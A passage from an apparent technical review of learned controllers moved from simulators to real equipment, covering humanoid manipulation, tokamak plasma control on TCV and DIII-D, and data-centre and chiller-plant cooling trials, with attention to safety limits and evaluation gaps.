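Success also dropped early in training, before it recovered and passed the base controller's level. Silver and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic, whose predictions of return are poor at first and push the correction in bad directions. They already trained the critic alone before letting the correction change, and a stricter test for ending this phase made the drop smaller. The drop is harmless in simulation, but on a real plant a working controller would get worse for a while, and the final success rate would not show it.

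### What a limit on the correction guarantees

Clipping seems to offer protection during this period, since even an untrained network can then move each command only slightly. How much protection it gives depends on the plant. Let $x_t$ be the deviation of some quantity, such as a pressure, from its normal value while the base controller is running, and let $r_t$ be the learned correction, clipped to at most 0.2 in either direction:

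$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + 0.5\,r_t$$

The number $a$ is the fraction of a deviation that is still there one step later. Each step's correction adds at most 0.1, and the base controller shrinks what earlier steps have added. The lasting deviation is therefore at most

$$0.1\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-a}.$$

If $a = 0.8$ in the simulator, this limit is 0.5, whatever the network does. If the real plant has $a = 0.95$, the limit is 2.0, and a network that keeps pushing in one direction will pass 0.5 after six steps. If $a$ is 1 or more, there is no limit. How well clipping protects the plant therefore depends on how well the designer knows the base controller's behavior on the real equipment.

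Engineers can measure this before any learning starts by running the base controller alone, disturbing the plant slightly and watching it recover. At $a = 0.8$ a deviation halves in about three steps, and at $a = 0.95$ in 13 or 14. If they find the slower recovery, they can restore the original limit of 0.5 by clipping the correction to 0.05 instead of 0.2. However, the network can then cancel a steady disturbance of at most 0.025 per step, compared with 0.1 before.

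The measurement holds only near the point where the engineer made it, because a plant that recovers quickly in normal operation may recover slowly, or not at all, close to a limit. Tasks that involve contact are another problem, because a small change in the command can have a large effect. For example, a correction of a few millimetres can tip over a block.

### Training a humanoid on hardware

Many recent base controllers are neural networks trained to copy human demonstrations. They often plan a sequence of commands at once, which makes them slow to react to surprises. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) therefore adds a correction at every control step while the base controller plans less often, but it trains the correction in simulation.

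In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained such corrections directly on a real humanoid. The robot had wheels, two arms and two five-fingered hands, and each command contained 29 joint positions. The base policy had learned from roughly 1,000 demonstrations per task.

In the first task, the robot had to pick up a small woolly ball and put it into a box. The base policy succeeded in 14% of attempts and failed mostly because the hand hovered or missed. After 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot data, the corrected policy succeeded in 64%. In the second task, one hand had to pass a soft package to the other. The success rate rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts and 76 minutes of robot data. The whole process took longer than these times because updating the networks was slower than collecting the data.

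In each round of testing, Ankile and colleagues drew a random scene, ran both policies from the same starting position, and told the evaluator only afterwards which policy was which. Changes in lighting or in the evaluator's judgement are therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

This work still used simulation to choose the learning method. In one simulated task, their method needed 200,000 steps, while a common alternative that discards its data after each update needed 40 million. At the simulator's 20 commands per second, that is about three hours of continuous operation for the first and 23 days for the second, so few laboratories would make this comparison on a robot.

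### Failures along the way

The success rate rose from 23% to 64%, and if it stayed between these two values during training, the robot failed between 123 and 264 of its 343 attempts at the handover. An operator marked each attempt as a success or let it run out, then put everything back in place. Failures hardly matter with a package, but a chemical reactor can't be reset this way.

Ankile and colleagues used force sensors in the wrists to enforce safety limits and software to keep the robot from hitting itself. But the reward was 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so training gave the policy no reason to prefer a gentle failure to a violent one. The reported success rates do not show how often the robot triggered the force limits, which is what an operator of dangerous equipment would most want to know.

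They did find that the base policy restrained the learned behaviour. Policies trained without it became faster but more aggressive, and unsuitable for real equipment. However, the learned behaviour also stays close to the base policy, so if the base policy approaches a task in the wrong way, a small correction will not find a better approach.

*Res-HIL* trains the correction on human interventions in states where the base policy fails, instead of relying on trial and error. This should reduce the number of unguided attempts, but the person must notice the problem in time. That is realistic for an arm about to miss a cup, but not for a plant that fails within milliseconds.

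Safety during learning matters more when the robot touches people. Wang (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real Learning for Robot Manipulation*, adapts simulator-trained policies for robots that help people get dressed, using limited real data, some of it from kinds of sensing that the simulator cannot provide.

### Training on simulated and real data together

Designers can avoid trial and error on hardware altogether by having people operate the robot and training a policy to copy them. The policy then runs on the robot only when training is finished. However, demonstrations are expensive, so Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, added simulated ones. Their training minimizes a weighted sum of the copying errors on both kinds of data,

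$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{real}}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of training examples that come from the simulator.

The experiments covered three tasks on a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations each, and three on a humanoid at a table, with 20 each. People also gave a few dozen demonstrations in a simulator, and a program produced thousands more by cutting these into segments and recombining them for new object positions. Some of the simulated scenes loosely resembled the real task, while others came from older collections made for different purposes.

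The policies succeeded in 45.3% of attempts on average with real data alone, and in 83.2% with both kinds of simulated data added. Closing a cabinet door contributes a lot to this difference because success on that task rose from 10% to 100%. Without it, the averages are 52.4% and 79.8%.

The simulated scenes did not have to match reality closely, but some differences mattered more than others. On one humanoid task, success fell from 95% to 70% when the simulated camera no longer roughly matched the real one. Real data also remained essential. On the same task, the best mixture contained 99% simulated examples, and success fell as low as 60% when the simulated share was raised further, up to 99.9%.

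Simulated data also helped in situations missing from the real demonstrations. Maddukuri and colleagues removed all real demonstrations with the object in the middle of the work area and then tested the policies there. Simulated data raised success from 43% to 100% on the humanoid and from 11% to 28% on the arm.

This result may not carry over to hazardous plants, where operators could record normal running and simulate the dangerous conditions. A cup obeys the same physics in the middle of a table as at the edge, but a plant near its limits may behave quite differently from one in normal running. Maddukuri and colleagues also expect difficulties with liquids and soft objects, which are hard to simulate accurately.

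### Whether simulated data can replace real data

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the company Physical Intelligence and a co-author of the block insertion experiment, argued in the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) against relying on substitutes for real robot data, such as simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. According to readers' replies to Levine, the central argument is that a model can use substitute data only where the substitute and the real robot overlap, and that more capable models are better at telling the two apart. Designers can hide the differences, but doing so weakens the model. Substitutes should therefore supplement real data rather than replace it.

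In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Levine compared a robot model with a pilot in a flight simulator. The pilot knows that the goal is to fly a real aircraft, but a model trained on several kinds of data has no such goal and learns the simulator as one more task. Levine expects simulation to become more useful once models have learned enough from real data. A related finding gives this some support. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which Levine co-wrote, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found that robots with larger and more varied earlier training data gained more from recordings of people.

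Some replies disagree. One accepts that real-world experience is the best training data but considers this obvious, and questions how much of it a robot needs, since tennis players develop most of their skill in drills. Another suggests that enough domain randomization could reduce the bias that designers build into a simulator, and that simulators might improve faster than models get better at recognizing them.

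Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, describes a change of mind on the same question. Jang used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of data from robots operated in customers' homes. Companies now train on millions of hours of first-person video, and Jang reports that learning to control a particular robot then takes only a small amount of data from that robot. This is good evidence that other data can replace most of the data from the target robot. It is weaker evidence about simulators, because a video of a hand opening a jar records real friction, whether or not anyone understands it.

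Both sides of the debate have commercial interests. Physical Intelligence builds its models on real-world data, and in May 2026 Levine was still arguing for such data in Heater (2026), *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*. *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (Rudin, 2026) warns against dependence on human-operated robots, and Rudin's company sells a platform for training in simulation instead.

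The results of Maddukuri and colleagues fit the moderate version of Levine's position, since simulated data helped a great deal and too small a share of real data hurt. Developers have less choice of data for a hazardous plant than for a kitchen robot, because nobody can collect thousands of real recordings of a reactor close to failure. A policy that has to act in those conditions must learn mostly from simulation. Levine told Patel that simulated experience lets a system rehearse and compare alternatives, but that information about the world has to come from somewhere else. More training in the simulator will not supply information about how the plant behaves near failure if nobody has measured it.

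## Plasma experiments: simulator-trained controllers on working tokamaks

Learned plasma controllers are trained in simulators or on recordings of earlier discharges. A discharge is one run of the machine, typically a few seconds long on a research tokamak. These controllers have controlled real plasmas since 2022, though some of those discharges ended badly.

### Plasma shape, vertical instability and disruptions

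The plasma in a tokamak is a gas of charged particles at tens of millions of degrees. Large coils and an electric current in the plasma produce the magnetic field that keeps the particles away from the vessel wall. Other coils shape the plasma by pushing and pulling on its current. The shape affects how well the plasma holds its heat and where escaping particles strike the wall. Many shapes include an *X-point*, a place on the plasma's boundary where the shaping field and the field of the plasma current cancel. Particles that leak out near it follow the field lines to a part of the wall built to withstand the heat.

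Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold heat but makes it unstable. The coils that stretch it attract it from above and below. If the plasma drifts upwards, it gets closer to the upper coils, which then pull harder. A small displacement $z_0$ grows as

$$z(t) = z_0\,e^{\gamma t}$$

unless the controller reverses it. Currents induced in the metal vessel slow this growth to a timescale of milliseconds.

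An uncontrolled plasma can end in a *disruption*, a sudden collapse that dumps the plasma's heat and current into the surrounding structure. Research tokamaks withstand many disruptions, but Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few could irreversibly damage ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France.

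A conventional control system calculates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements during the discharge (*equilibrium reconstruction*), because no sensor measures it directly. PID loops then correct precomputed coil currents. These systems usually work well, but engineers have to redo much of the design for each new shape.

### A simulator for the TCV tokamak

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced most of this system with a single neural network. They tested it on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. Ten thousand times a second, the network read 92 measurements of magnetic fields and coil currents and set the voltages of 19 coils.

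The training simulator, FGE, calculates the currents in the coils and the vessel from circuit equations. It then finds a plasma in which the magnetic force on the current density $\mathbf{J}$ balances the pressure gradient:

$$\mathbf{J}\times\mathbf{B} = \nabla p$$

FGE does not model how heat and current move through the plasma. It represents the pressure and current profiles with simple polynomials that depend on the total current, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, and how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. It also assumes perfect symmetry around the ring, so it cannot simulate instabilities that break this symmetry.

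Degrave and colleagues used domain randomization for three properties they could not know in advance: the plasma's electrical resistance, its relative pressure and the concentration of its current. They based the ranges on past experiments and drew the values on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a value was as likely as halving it.

The sensor model added a delay and random noise, both fitted to recordings of a steady plasma. The power-supply model had a fixed delay, a fixed bias and an offset that changed from episode to episode. Degrave and colleagues describe the power-supply model as a conservative approximation of the real supplies. Training ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days.

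### Learned-region avoidance

The researchers knew that FGE models the plasma poorly in some conditions. To keep the policy out of them, they ended the episode and gave a large negative reward whenever the simulated plasma reached those conditions, a technique they call *learned-region avoidance*. The same mechanism enforces operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

The researchers also dealt with a fault in the real power supplies without having to reproduce it in the simulator. When the current in a coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the supply can get stuck and deliver no current for a long time. The researchers marked coil currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when a current had to change direction, so that the current crossed zero quickly.

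This is an easy and sensible way to use a simulator with known faults. But like the penalty on a humanoid's braking power, it covers only those faults, and a disturbance can still push the real plasma into a region where the policy has had almost no training.

### Tracking errors on TCV

Each discharge began under a conventional controller, which formed the plasma and held it until a preset handover time. The learned policy then took over without any further training on the tokamak. Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable for errors to reach 5 kA in the plasma current and 2 cm in the shape. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

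| Discharge | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of basic manoeuvres | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall plasma, elongation 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| D-shape facing the wrong way (negative triangularity) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" with two nearby X-points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The tall plasma was the hardest to stabilize. Its vertical instability had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, so a displacement doubled every half millisecond, or every five commands. In another experiment, the policy held two plasmas in the vessel at once for the full 200-millisecond test.

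The researchers measured these errors with equilibrium reconstruction after each discharge. The reconstruction agrees with camera images of the boundary to about 1 cm, so the smallest errors in the table are below its accuracy. It also assumes the same force balance as FGE, so it could not have exposed an error in that assumption. The results are still strong evidence of transfer, because policies trained in a badly wrong simulator would have lost control of the tall plasma within milliseconds. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because the table describes single discharges and Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. They recommend a fallback controller or an interlock on any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

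### A better simulated score and a worse discharge

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on TCV, tested whether further gains in simulation would carry over to the real tokamak. The researchers sought to improve accuracy and reduce training time. The 2022 policies left a lasting offset in the plasma current. A network without memory cannot accumulate past errors as the integral term of a PID loop does, so they gave it the average error so far as an extra input. This considerably reduced the offset in simulation. They preferred this to a network with memory, which they thought more likely to overfit to the simulator.

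To improve accuracy, they used *reward shaping*, here changing how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The original reward was at its maximum for shape errors up to 0.5 cm and fell to a tenth of its maximum at 5 cm. The shaped reward peaked only at zero error and fell to a tenth of its maximum at 2.5 cm, so the policy still gained from removing the last few millimetres of error. They then had three policies hold the same simple plasma for one second.

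| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated software and shaped reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

Updating the software roughly halved the error both in simulation and on TCV. Reward shaping halved the simulated error again, but the error on TCV rose by almost a quarter. The error on TCV was about twice as large as the simulated error for the updated policy and nearly five times as large for the shaped one.

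Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity was the cause. It was near the edge of the training range during the shaped policy's discharge, and this policy may have tolerated such variation less well. The error was small at first and grew during the discharge, which is consistent with a difference whose effects accumulate in the coil currents. Each policy was tested in only one discharge, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, and even the order of the last two policies could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless concluded that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit for this task.

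The snowflake experiment ended in a disruption that the tracking error does not reflect. The shaped reward emphasized the positions of the two X-points. With this reward, the X-point error fell from 3.46 to 0.27 cm (92%) in simulation and from 3.66 to 1.74 cm (about 52%) on TCV. The policy brought the X-points from 34 cm apart to the target distance of 6.7 cm. Then the vertical oscillations grew, the boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover.

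The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before the policy lost control of the plasma. The 2022 policy had twice the X-point error but completed a nearly identical manoeuvre, so ranking the two by tracking error alone would favour the policy that lost control.

### DIII-D and the treatment of pressure

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025 preprint; published in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026) describe two generations of shape controllers for DIII-D in San Diego, the largest magnetic fusion machine in the United States. They trained both generations in NSFsim, a simulator that combines the magnetic force balance with a simplified calculation of heat flow and includes the switching circuits that set the coil voltages.

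Pressure pushes the plasma outwards, so a hotter plasma needs different coil currents to stay in the same place. For the first generation, the program chose random starting temperatures between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts at the centre (roughly 12 to 58 million degrees). It did not simulate the particle beams that heat the real plasma, so every simulated plasma cooled during its episode and the policies trained mostly on falling pressure.

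On DIII-D, a first-generation policy controlled a strongly heated plasma for three seconds, although its training episodes had lasted at most one second. It kept the centre of the plasma in place, even after the operators switched off the separate fast controller for vertical position. However, the plasma expanded and its outer boundary moved much closer to the wall, because the pressure was higher than in the reference discharge and the policy produced 15% less total coil current. Across the tests of first-generation policies, shape errors generally grew with pressure.

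For the second generation, the researchers took measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor of up to 4 and held them constant throughout each episode, so that the policies trained under sustained high pressure. On DIII-D, the policies kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm of their targets, and changes in beam power had no visible effect on the position. The height of the X-point remained inaccurate, typically by 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled for in training.

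The randomization in the first generation was wide but left out steady heating, just as varying the damping left out the robot joint's sticking. The comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation, because the second generation also used a different reference discharge and more starting states. The error statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 discharges. This excludes transients, which an operator worried about contact with the wall would also want to see.

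A later policy from the same group can follow moving targets. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and Granovskiy (2026) disabled a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training episode so that one policy could handle many combinations of failed sensors. In simulation, its mean shape error on an unfamiliar fixed shape was 2.01 cm. On DIII-D it carried out two manoeuvres, and the researchers describe the tracking qualitatively.

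### Simulators learned from past discharges

Some plasma behaviour is too slow to calculate for training. In a *tearing instability*, magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and often leads to a disruption. Physics codes that predict it need massive computations. Seo and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on recorded DIII-D discharges to predict the normalized plasma pressure $\beta_N$ and the likelihood $T$ of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. This network then served as the simulator. The policy chose the beam power and one aspect of the plasma's shape, and its reward was

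$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T < k\\ k - T & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the risk that the designer will tolerate. A policy trained with a lower $k$ should be more cautious.

Policies with $k = 0.5$ and $k = 0.7$ each kept a DIII-D plasma stable until the planned end of its main phase. The run with the most cautious policy, $k = 0.2$, ended in a disruption. The policy kept the predicted risk very low for five seconds. Then a large instability developed, which the prediction network could forecast 300 milliseconds in advance, and the policy tried to reduce the beam power. But the power was already at the minimum the operators had set to keep the plasma from dropping into a state that holds heat less well. The training had not included this minimum, which a cautious policy often reaches because it often reduces power.

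Seo and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal threshold, but they tested each threshold in only one discharge, which is not enough to show that 0.5 is the best value. A policy with $k = 0.2$ might have done well if its training had included the limit.

In the same session, all but one of the discharges before the learned controller took over had disrupted, and only two did afterwards. One was the $k = 0.2$ discharge, and the other followed a loss of control over the plasma current that was unrelated to the policy. The improvement is encouraging, but the researchers did not alternate the two kinds of control, so other changes during the session may have contributed. The drop in disruptions is better evidence than their graphs of tearing risk, which come from the same network used to train the policy.

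In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) found another gap between learned simulators and live control. They trained their simulator on about 16,000 DIII-D discharges, using smooth profiles that physicists reconstruct after a discharge, but the controller gets faster and noisier estimates during one. Training a simulator on the noisy estimates failed, so they trained a second network to turn the smooth profiles into realistic real-time readings and gave these to the policy. In simulated tests with such readings, this reduced the penalty for poor control of the plasma's rotation from 1,032 to 405.

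They then tried two policies on DIII-D, each in one discharge. The typical error in rotation was 27 km/s, or 20% of the average target. For electron temperature it was 0.72 keV, or 52%, mostly because the plasma was too hot throughout. Sonker and colleagues present these discharges as demonstrations of feasibility, and the temperature error is too large to support a stronger claim.

*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups in China have also used learned magnetic controllers on the tokamaks EAST and HL-3. The HL-3 group used a simulator learned from data, and the EAST work dealt with large transient disturbances. Success on several machines makes it unlikely that the TCV results depended on something peculiar to TCV.

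### Safety limits around the learned controller

On DIII-D, many learned controllers now run inside a common framework called PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes its four stages. The first collects the measurements and checks them for problems such as outdated readings or impossible temperatures. The second runs the learned models, and the third runs the controllers that turn the models' outputs into requests. The fourth restricts every request to a permitted range before passing it to the machine's older control software. At least nine experiments have used the framework, including one in which a reinforcement-learning controller set the heating power directly.

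PACMAN issues no command for a cycle if an essential measurement is missing or faulty, or if two controllers make conflicting requests for the same equipment. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command, and suggest that a future version could start a controlled shutdown instead. They also rule out using PACMAN against sudden vertical displacements, because these can develop in less than a millisecond and each PACMAN cycle takes several milliseconds.

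Limits on commands protect the equipment that carries them out, such as a beam or a gas valve, but they protect the plasma much less. In the failed $k = 0.2$ discharge, the beam power stayed within its permitted range throughout.

### Tests in simulation only

Researchers also use simulators to estimate how a policy would perform on a different plant. This requires no tokamak time, but it cannot reveal an error that all the simulators share.

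Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained one policy for a simulated ITER-sized plasma and then froze the policy. It adjusts the plasma current, beam power and vertical stretch to control the stored heat and the *safety factor*. The safety factor is the number of times a magnetic field line goes around the ring the long way for each turn the short way, and low values make a plasma less stable. The simulator, TORAX, calculates how heat and current move through the plasma and supports several models of heat transport, so the researchers trained the policy with one model and tested it with two others. At the same time, they changed the density, the conditions near the edge and the share of beam power absorbed.

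The typical error was 3.2% in the training simulator and 5.3% and 4.3% in the other two. Testing in the other two is stricter than drawing new parameters for the same equations. However, all three simulators leave out the delays of the real heating systems and coils, and the lower-level controllers between the policy and the machine. The policy also came from a single training run.

In another test, Choi and colleagues added 50 megajoules to the reading of stored heat, with a target of 270 megajoules. The policy brought the false reading back to 273, which they count as a sign that it responds to measurements and has not memorized commands. The true value therefore fell to about 223. Any feedback controller that relies on a single sensor would do the same, so robustness to errors in the physics model does not protect a controller from a faulty sensor reading.

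Adishchev and colleagues simulated the start of a discharge on EAST. Their policy has to enlarge a small round plasma touching the inner wall, raise its current and detach it from the wall by forming two X-points. In tests on 1,024 combinations of targets, the policy formed the new configuration in 86%, held it for more than half a second in 67% and kept it to the end of the 1.2-second episode in 58%. When the target current was above 300 kA, it kept the configuration to the end in only 28% of cases.

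In the three episodes Adishchev and colleagues describe in detail, the safety factor at the centre of the plasma settled at 0.5 to 0.6. This is implausible for a real tokamak, because when the central value falls below 1, an instability normally sets in that repeatedly mixes the core and drives the value back up towards 1. The simulator apparently lacks this effect, and they don't explain the low values. They intend the policy for planning discharges and consider it too inaccurate for real-time control. The low values are a problem even for planning, because the success rates come from simulated plasmas that EAST probably could not produce.

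### From short discharges to a power plant

A few seconds of operation is long enough to test a controller against some hazards but far too short for others. At the growth rate of TCV's tall plasma, half a second spans 700 growth times, so a policy that holds the plasma for that long has stabilized it under those conditions. That run gives almost no information about how the policy would handle sensor drift, wall erosion or aging power supplies. Training also gave such slow effects little weight, because in both the 2022 TCV work and the DIII-D shape controllers, a reward 10 milliseconds ahead counted for little more than a third as much as an immediate one.

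Degrave and colleagues are confident that their method would work on other tokamaks, because all existing ones obey the magnetic equations that FGE solves. This is a good argument for magnetic control, and engineers have long designed conventional controllers from the same equations. It does not extend to the pressure and heating of a power plant's plasma, where fusion reactions would supply much of the heat. A change in pressure would then change the heating, which would change the pressure again. The first DIII-D controllers had trouble with ordinary beam heating because their training had left it out.

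New machines also lack the recordings that made the experiments on TCV and DIII-D possible. Both teams took their parameter ranges or starting states from earlier discharges on the same tokamak. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts and aims for a first plasma in 2027. As of December 2026, SPARC has had no discharges, so a policy for it has to rely on simulation and data from other machines, and operators cannot yet test it on SPARC.

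Subbotin and colleagues expect a power plant to run for much longer than a research tokamak and to have fewer working sensors and coils because of the shielding around the plasma. One advantage they see is that a plant would operate in a narrow range of conditions. Designers could train the policy for that range, treat everything outside it as a failure and hand over to a protection system. The policy would then have to handle fewer conditions, but the protection system would have to detect the failure within milliseconds and shut down a plasma that is already outside its normal range.

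## Field trials: learned control of cooling in buildings and data centres

Learned controllers have run cooling systems for months at a time, far longer than any plasma discharge. Engineers trained some in simulators and others on records from the plant, so the trials also test an alternative to simulation.

### Chiller plants and supervisory control

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water. Pumps send the water through coils, where it absorbs heat from the air, and a refrigeration machine called a chiller cools it again. The chiller passes the heat to a second water loop, which carries it to cooling towers outdoors. Running the tower fans faster uses more power, but it returns colder water to the chiller, which then needs less. The fan speed that uses the least power overall depends on the weather, the cooling load and which machines are running.

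A *setpoint* is the target value for a quantity, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Ordinary feedback loops, often PID loops, hold each quantity at its setpoint. A set of hand-written rules, the *sequence of operations*, picks the setpoints and switches machines on and off. In *supervisory control*, a learned policy picks the setpoints instead, and the ordinary loops still track them. Because these loops handle fast disturbances, the policy only has to act every few minutes. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes supervisory control as one of several uses for a learned policy, which could also tune a PID loop's gains or replace the loop.

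### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind used neural networks to recommend cooling settings for data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes networks that learned from past sensor readings to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would not breach operating limits. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

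Evans and Gao report a 40% reduction in cooling energy, which cut the PUE overhead (all energy that does not go to the computers) by 15%. At a site with 10 kW of overhead for every 100 kW of computing, a 15% cut in overhead would save 1.5 kW out of 110 kW, or 1.4% of the total. Their published graph covers one typical test day, on which PUE dropped when the recommendations were switched on and rose when they were switched off. The graph is good evidence of an effect that day, but it cannot establish a saving over a year.

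Two years later, the system controlled the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), it predicted the effects of possible actions every five minutes, discarded those with low-confidence predictions and chose the one predicted to use the least energy within the safety constraints. The local control system checked the choice against its own limits, and operators could return to the old rules at any time. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Other changes at the sites may explain some of the improvement, since the comparison was with past performance.

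Neither announcement mentions reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore does not classify the data-centre work as reinforcement learning without a primary source confirming it. However, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, describes its reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

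The disagreement is partly about words. A program that learns to predict the consequences of actions and then picks the action with the best predicted result fits both "reinforcement learning" and "predictive control". *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) uses both terms for a separate Google controller. None of these sources describes a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator, which matters more for the question of transfer than the choice of term.

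Lazic and colleagues controlled the fans and water valves of many dozens of air-handling units on a server floor. Their program varied the commands at random within safe ranges for three hours and fitted a linear model to the results. It then used the model to plan ahead, and replanned every 30 seconds. They compared about a day of this control with a week of PID control in similar conditions. Costs were 6% lower with the same temperature targets, and 9% lower when the program controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. PID control was cheaper when the supply water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a precise figure for the savings would need longer experiments.

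### Two commercial chiller plants

Luo and colleagues tested their controller, BCOOLER, at a chiller plant that served several university buildings and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 commands, including water temperatures, flow and pressure, and the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps in use.

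The researchers had no accurate simulator of the plants, so BCOOLER learned from less than a year of records and then from its own operation. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each possible command, and the controller used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Let $\mu_E(a)$ be the average predicted energy use for command $a$, and $\sigma_E(a)$ the spread among the networks. BCOOLER normally chose

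$$\arg\min_a\; \mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_c(a)+\sigma_c(a)\leq u_c \;\text{ for every limit } c,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same two numbers for a quantity with an upper limit $u_c$. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 7.2 °C and the average prediction is 7.0 °C. With a spread of 0.1 °C the command is acceptable, and with a spread of 0.3 °C it is not. In 5% of decisions, the program favoured uncertain commands instead, to collect informative data. The spread is an imperfect safeguard, because ten networks trained on the same records can agree and all be wrong.

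At first, the networks' predictions barely depended on the commands. The old rules had kept many setpoints constant, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal the fault. The researchers therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as the fact that two chillers running at low load use more energy than one. They reduced the number of inputs and eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

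Writing down the limits was also difficult. Facility managers had never had to state them so precisely, and the final list had 59 constraints on commands and 24 on measurements. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted command. When that happened, or when BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance, it handed control back to the sequence of operations, and a person had to switch BCOOLER back on.

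The researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on each day of the week over two weeks. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The university plant used 9% less energy under BCOOLER, and the commercial building used 13% less. Trane had tuned the old rules before the trial, so the baseline was stronger than an average plant's.

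BCOOLER's savings are among the most convincing in the field, though they were measured over three months rather than a full year. It stayed within most limits about as often as the old rules did. The researchers could not test which of their many additions mattered, because each comparison would have taken weeks of operation.

A learned controller can depend on a particular sensor, as BCOOLER did. The water from a chiller had to stay below 7.2 °C (45 °F) at a sensor in the shared supply pipe, but the chiller's own sensor read about 1.1 °C higher. BCOOLER learned to raise the chiller's setpoint to 8.3 °C, which brought the shared reading to the limit and saved energy. If the shared sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm.

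### Server rooms, a Meta pilot and a heated home

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy entirely on recorded data, without trying commands on the plant. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,000 hours of tests of such a policy in 2024, in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The policy directly set the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 air-cooling units per room, replacing separate PID loops. No temperature exceeded its safety limit, but if violations occur at random, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible with a rate of about one a month.

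Zhan and colleagues report that the policy cut the energy use of the air-cooling units, relative to that of the servers, by 14 to 21%. It did so by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly more. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so a fan that turns 10% slower uses 27% less power. Opening the valves increases the load on the chillers elsewhere in the building, and the reported savings don't include the extra energy they use. The air-cooling units also account for a small part of the total, drawing about 25 kW in one room where the servers drew 555 kW.

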